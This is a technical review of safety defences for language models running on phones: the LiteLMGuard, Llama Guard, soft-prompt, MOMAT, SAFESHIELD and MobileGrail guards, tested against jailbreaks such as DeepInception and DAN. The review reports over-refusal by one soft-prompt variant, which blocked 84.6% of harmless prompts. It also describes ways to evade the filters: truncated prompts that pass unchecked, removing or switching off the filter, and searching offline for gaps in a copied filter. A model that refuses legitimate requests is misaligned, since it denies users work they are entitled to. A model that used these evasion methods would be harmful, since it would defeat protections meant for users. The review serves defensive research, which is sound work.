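Without the filter, Phi-2, RedPajama and InternLM 2.5 each had an unsafe response rate above 80%, even for plain requests. The filter removed at least 87% of unsafe responses on average and stopped every DeepInception prompt. A model that answers 80% of harmful requests would answer about 10% with such a filter. By comparison, Phi-4-mini, one of the safer small models in Wang and colleagues' tests, answered 14.3% of plain requests with no filter. The two studies used different prompts and judges, so the comparison is rough.

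The filter added about 135 milliseconds per prompt. The averages ranged from 105 to 157 milliseconds across a OnePlus 12, a Pixel 8 and a Samsung S21, and the slowest single check took about 480 milliseconds. Jailbreak prompts are usually much longer than plain requests, but checking them took no more time, so the app may be padding or cutting every prompt to a fixed length before checking it. If it cuts long prompts, the rest of the text reaches the model unchecked. *GuardNet* (2026) describes this as a known weakness of small detectors, which often inspect only a limited stretch of the input.

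### How far to trust the 87%

Nakka and colleagues scored the responses by phrase matching, so the rates above 80% are probably too high. However, screenshots show Phi-2 and RedPajama giving real instructions for crimes. The choice of judge matters less for the 87% relative effectiveness. A blocked prompt can't produce a harmful answer under any judge, so this figure mostly measures the share of harmful prompts that the filter catches.

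The bigger problem is that the phone tests contained only harmful prompts. Nakka and colleagues report 94% filtering accuracy and rank their filter second among the guard models they compared, but a filter that blocked everything would have earned a perfect score, as in CyCraft's test. The perfect result against DeepInception is particularly hard to interpret because the filter may have recognised the harmful request inside the story, or it may block anything in that story format.

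The only evidence on harmless prompts comes from the classifier's development. On test prompts from its own GPT-4o data set, its two error rates were 1.6% and 2.9%. The paper doesn't specify which label counts as positive, so either could be the share of harmless prompts it blocked. Both are low, but real users' messages will differ more from the training data than those prompts did.

Some of the harmful test prompts may also have resembled training prompts. The team compared every training prompt with every test prompt and found 26 highly similar pairs out of 122,000 for AdvBench, and 124 out of 292,800 for Behaviors. The test used only 50 AdvBench and 120 Behaviors prompts, so depending on how the pairs are distributed, up to 26 of the AdvBench prompts and all of the Behaviors prompts could have a close match in the training data. The team could settle this by reporting how many test prompts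 have at least one close match.

Nobody attacked the filter itself. DeepInception and AutoDAN target the language model, and an attacker who knew about the filter would keep rewording a request until it got past both the filter and the model. Filters also become less effective as new attacks appear. The security company Sangfor put a guard model with 1.7 billion weights into service in March 2026, after training it on about 200,000 records. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) reports that the threats it missed between April and June included three new jailbreak styles and three harmful topics it did not cover. A classifier trained on 2,440 prompts probably has more gaps.

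The filter also addresses only part of the threat that Nakka and colleagues describe. They worry about someone uploading a model that turns harmful when quantized, as in the attacks by Egashira and colleagues. A prompt filter helps if such a model no longer refuses harmful requests, but not if it inserts security holes into ordinary code, because the user's request is harmless and the filter never checks the model's answer.

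### Was quantization to blame?

The paper presents the filter as a defence against weaknesses that quantization causes, but it reports no tests of the seven models at full precision, so nobody can tell whether quantization weakened the refusals or whether the models rarely refused to begin with. *Is On-Device AI Broken and Exploitable?* (Nakka, Dani and Saxena, 2024), an earlier study by the same group, has the same gap. It compared phone and server versions of three models for stereotypes, fairness and privacy, but tested responses to harmful questions only on the phone.

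Differences in safety training are a plausible explanation. All seven models were compressed with the same method, yet only three answered more than 80% of plain requests. The paper doesn't report how much safety training each model had. Training on human feedback is a common way to teach a model to refuse, and Microsoft released Phi-2 without it.

However, the original Phi-2 must have refused more than half of the prompts in Kadadekar's tests, because GPTQ lowered its refusal rate by 55 points, as measured by phrase matching. Quantization and the app's chat template may both have contributed to the result on the phones. Running the 170 plain requests on the full-precision models with the same template would be an easy way to find out.

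### Guard models that fit on a phone

A guard model is a language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Unlike LiteLMGuard, it can check the answer as well as the prompt, so it can catch a harmful answer to an innocent-looking request. But current guard models are large, with 1 to 9 billion weights, and take seconds to run on an ordinary processor, according to *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026).

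The smallest filter with published phone measurements is still Meta's *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues, 2024). It was built from Llama 3.2 1B, which takes up 2.8 GB in the phone software the team used. Removing 4 of the 16 layers and narrowing the rest cut this to 2.1 GB, and storing the weights in 4 bits cut it to about 0.5 GB. An ordinary Llama model scores 128,000 possible tokens at each step, but a guard needs only 20, such as "safe", "unsafe" and the numbers of the harm categories. Dropping the others from the output layer reduced the file to 440 MB.

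The team measured only the guard's speed on the phone, a Motorola Razr, where it produced its first token within 2.5 seconds. On Meta's internal English test set, the guard wrongly flagged 8.4% of harmless items, slightly fewer than the uncompressed 1B guard (9.0%) but about twice as many as the 8B one (4.0%). In German, it wrongly flagged 13.5%.

An error rate of 8.4% is high for everyday use. If one message in 100 is harmful, the guard would wrongly block about 8.3 of the 99 harmless messages (99 × 0.084) and correctly block at most one harmful one, so about nine in ten blocks would be mistakes. Ordinary messages are probably easier to classify than Meta's test items, so the error rate may be lower in practice, but an app's developer should measure it before turning on such a guard.

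Guard models also catch some attacks much better than others. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), Llama Guard cut the success rate of GCG's optimised suffixes from 13.0% to 2.0%. It made almost no difference (16.3% to 16.2%) against ActorAttack, which approaches its goal over several turns. The average success rate over six kinds of attack fell only from 11.0% to 7.1%.

### Building the guard into the prompt

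Running both a language model and a separate guard model on a phone takes a lot of memory. In *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (2026), Alfarra, Pinneri and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm train a single model to behave as if a guard were checking it. They leave the model's weights unchanged and add a soft prompt before the user's words. The soft prompt is a sequence of 100 learned vectors that don't correspond to any real text.

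For each training prompt, the original model writes an answer, and a guard model estimates the probability α that the answer is safe. Training then adjusts the soft prompt to reduce

loss = −α × min(0, log q(answer) − log α) − (1 − α) × min(0, log q(refusal) − log(1 − α))

where q is the probability that the model with the soft prompt gives the original answer or a fixed refusal. If α is 0.1, the second term pushes up the refusal until its probability reaches 0.9, and then stops. If α is close to 1, the first term preserves the original answer.

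The soft prompt takes under 1% more memory. For Llama 3.2 3B, it raises the computation per token by 9%, compared with 39% for a separate 1B guard.

The measured safety gain from the soft prompt depends on which model judges the answers. Judged by Llama Guard 3 8B, a larger relative of the guard used in training, the soft prompt improved safety on HarmBench by about 20%. Judged by Granite Guardian, an unrelated guard model, it raised the share of safe answers from 92.3% to 98.3% for Llama 3.2 1B and from 95.8% to 98.5% for the 3B model. DAN, a known jailbreak, still got unsafe answers from the 3B model 23% of the time, down from 63% without the soft prompt. Alfarra and colleagues expect that an attacker with access to the weights could break the defence.

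The phone tests measured only the model's usefulness, apart from a few example conversations. With the soft prompt, its score for following instructions fell from 68.9% to 65.4%, and its score on school mathematics fell from 52.5% to 48.5%. Such tests can miss excessive refusal. A second version of the soft prompt, trained with a different loss, scored 67.7% and 45.1%, which looks acceptable, but it refused 84.6% of 2,000 harmless prompts in a separate test. The original model refused 27.3% and the main version 36.1%. Because the original model had no defence, its refusal rate suggests that many of these prompts were borderline, or that phrase matching counted too many answers as refusals. One of the paper's examples of success is also debatable, because the protected model refuses a question about how people distributed pirated films 25 years ago.

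Only someone who can feed vectors into the model can add a soft prompt. That includes the model's maker and developers who ship an open model, but not apps that send text to AICore or to Apple's framework. *MoGUv2* (Du, Fan and colleagues, 2025) adds small components inside the model that shift it towards refusing when a request looks malicious. For phone-sized models, these components add fewer than 30 million weights.

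### Two systems from October 2026

The filter in *MOMAT* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compares each prompt with a library of harmful and harmless examples. An embedding model turns the prompt into 1,024 numbers, a search finds the ten closest examples in each section of the library, and a small network uses the similarities to estimate the probability of harm. On AdvBench, the filter reduced the attack success rate from 32.5% to zero for 4-bit Llama 2 7B and from 68.2% to zero for Mistral 7B. Refusals of harmless requests didn't rise.

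Perfect scores on both sides call for some caution. The paper reports no check for overlap between the library and the test prompts, and its tables name only AdvBench and a second set of harmful instructions, not particular jailbreaks. The library is also large for a phone:

162,084 examples × 1,024 numbers × 4 bytes = 664 MB

The embedding model adds about 600 MB at 16 bits. On a Raspberry Pi 5, a small hobby computer, the search alone took 150 milliseconds per prompt. The paper's headline speed-up of 4.69 million times comes from comparing that measurement with a simulation of a special memory chip.

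*SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) combines existing tools instead of building a new detector. The system checks the prompt, chooses how to handle it, looks up supporting documents and checks the answer before releasing it. With Qwen3-4B, it cut the number of successful HarmBench requests from 63 to one, out of 400. Removing the output check did not change the result, so the input check accounted for nearly all of the reduction.

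In a more balanced test of 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts, the system stopped 176 of the harmful ones, compared with 138 for the model alone, but it also blocked 21 harmless ones, compared with 3. On a harder collection that the team put together, it handled only 195 of 240 harmful or adversarial prompts correctly. The average delay on HarmBench was about 0.3 seconds, but only because most requests never reached the model. The paper reports no phone test, and one of the output checks would be slow on a phone because it generates several extra answers to see whether they agree.

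| Defence | Extra memory | Extra time | What the team measured on a phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLMGuard | At most 60 MB for 15 million weights | 0.135 s per prompt | Delay and unsafe responses |
| Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4 | 440 MB | Up to 2.5 s to the first token | Speed |
| Soft prompt | Under 1% of the model | About 9% more computation per token | Usefulness |
| MOMAT | About 1.3 GB | 0.15 s for the search, on a Raspberry Pi | Nothing |
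| SAFESHIELD | Not given | 0.3 s on mostly blocked requests, hardware not given | Nothing |

### When the owner can remove the filter

All of these defences run on hardware the user owns. The LiteLMGuard app has a switch that turns the filter off, which the researchers needed for their comparison. An ordinary app could leave the switch out, but anyone with an open model can load the same file into another app. Deleting a soft prompt is just as easy. Nakka and colleagues imagine a casual user who discovers that a model has no limits and gradually turns to harmful requests. A filter might discourage that person early on, but it won't stop someone who is already looking for a way around it.

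The software also has to act on the filter's decisions. Zhou and colleagues tested a version of their system that recorded each rejected prompt but still let it through. This version stopped 54.0% of harmful requests, down from 81.5%, although the input check was just as accurate. Someone could create the same fault on purpose by changing a single instruction in an app.

An attacker who leaves the filter in place can still test prompts against it in private. At 135 milliseconds per check, one phone can try about 27,000 prompts an hour. Nakka and colleagues have also published their training data and code, which helps researchers but also lets an attacker build a close copy of the filter and use a faster computer to search for its mistakes.

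Filters that belong to the operating system, such as Apple's, are harder to remove. Repairing the refusals in the model's weights leaves no separate filter to delete, but the owner of an open model can retrain it to remove them. Neither a filter nor a repair can reliably stop a determined person who controls a model's weights from misusing it.

Removal matters much less when the owner is the intended victim, because someone whose phone assistant reads a hostile web page has no reason to switch the filter off. Zhang and colleagues designed their guard, MobileGrail, for this case. It checks each action of a phone agent and keeps a running record of what the user authorised, separate from instructions that appeared on the screen, so that it can still recognise a wrong payee many steps later. In a test with a 27-billion-weight agent, it cut fully successful attacks from 13 to 3 of 110 tasks,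 and the agent completed 58 tasks instead of 48. The 4-bit version takes a median of 4.7 seconds per action on a phone processor, which would add about a minute and a half to a 20-step task.
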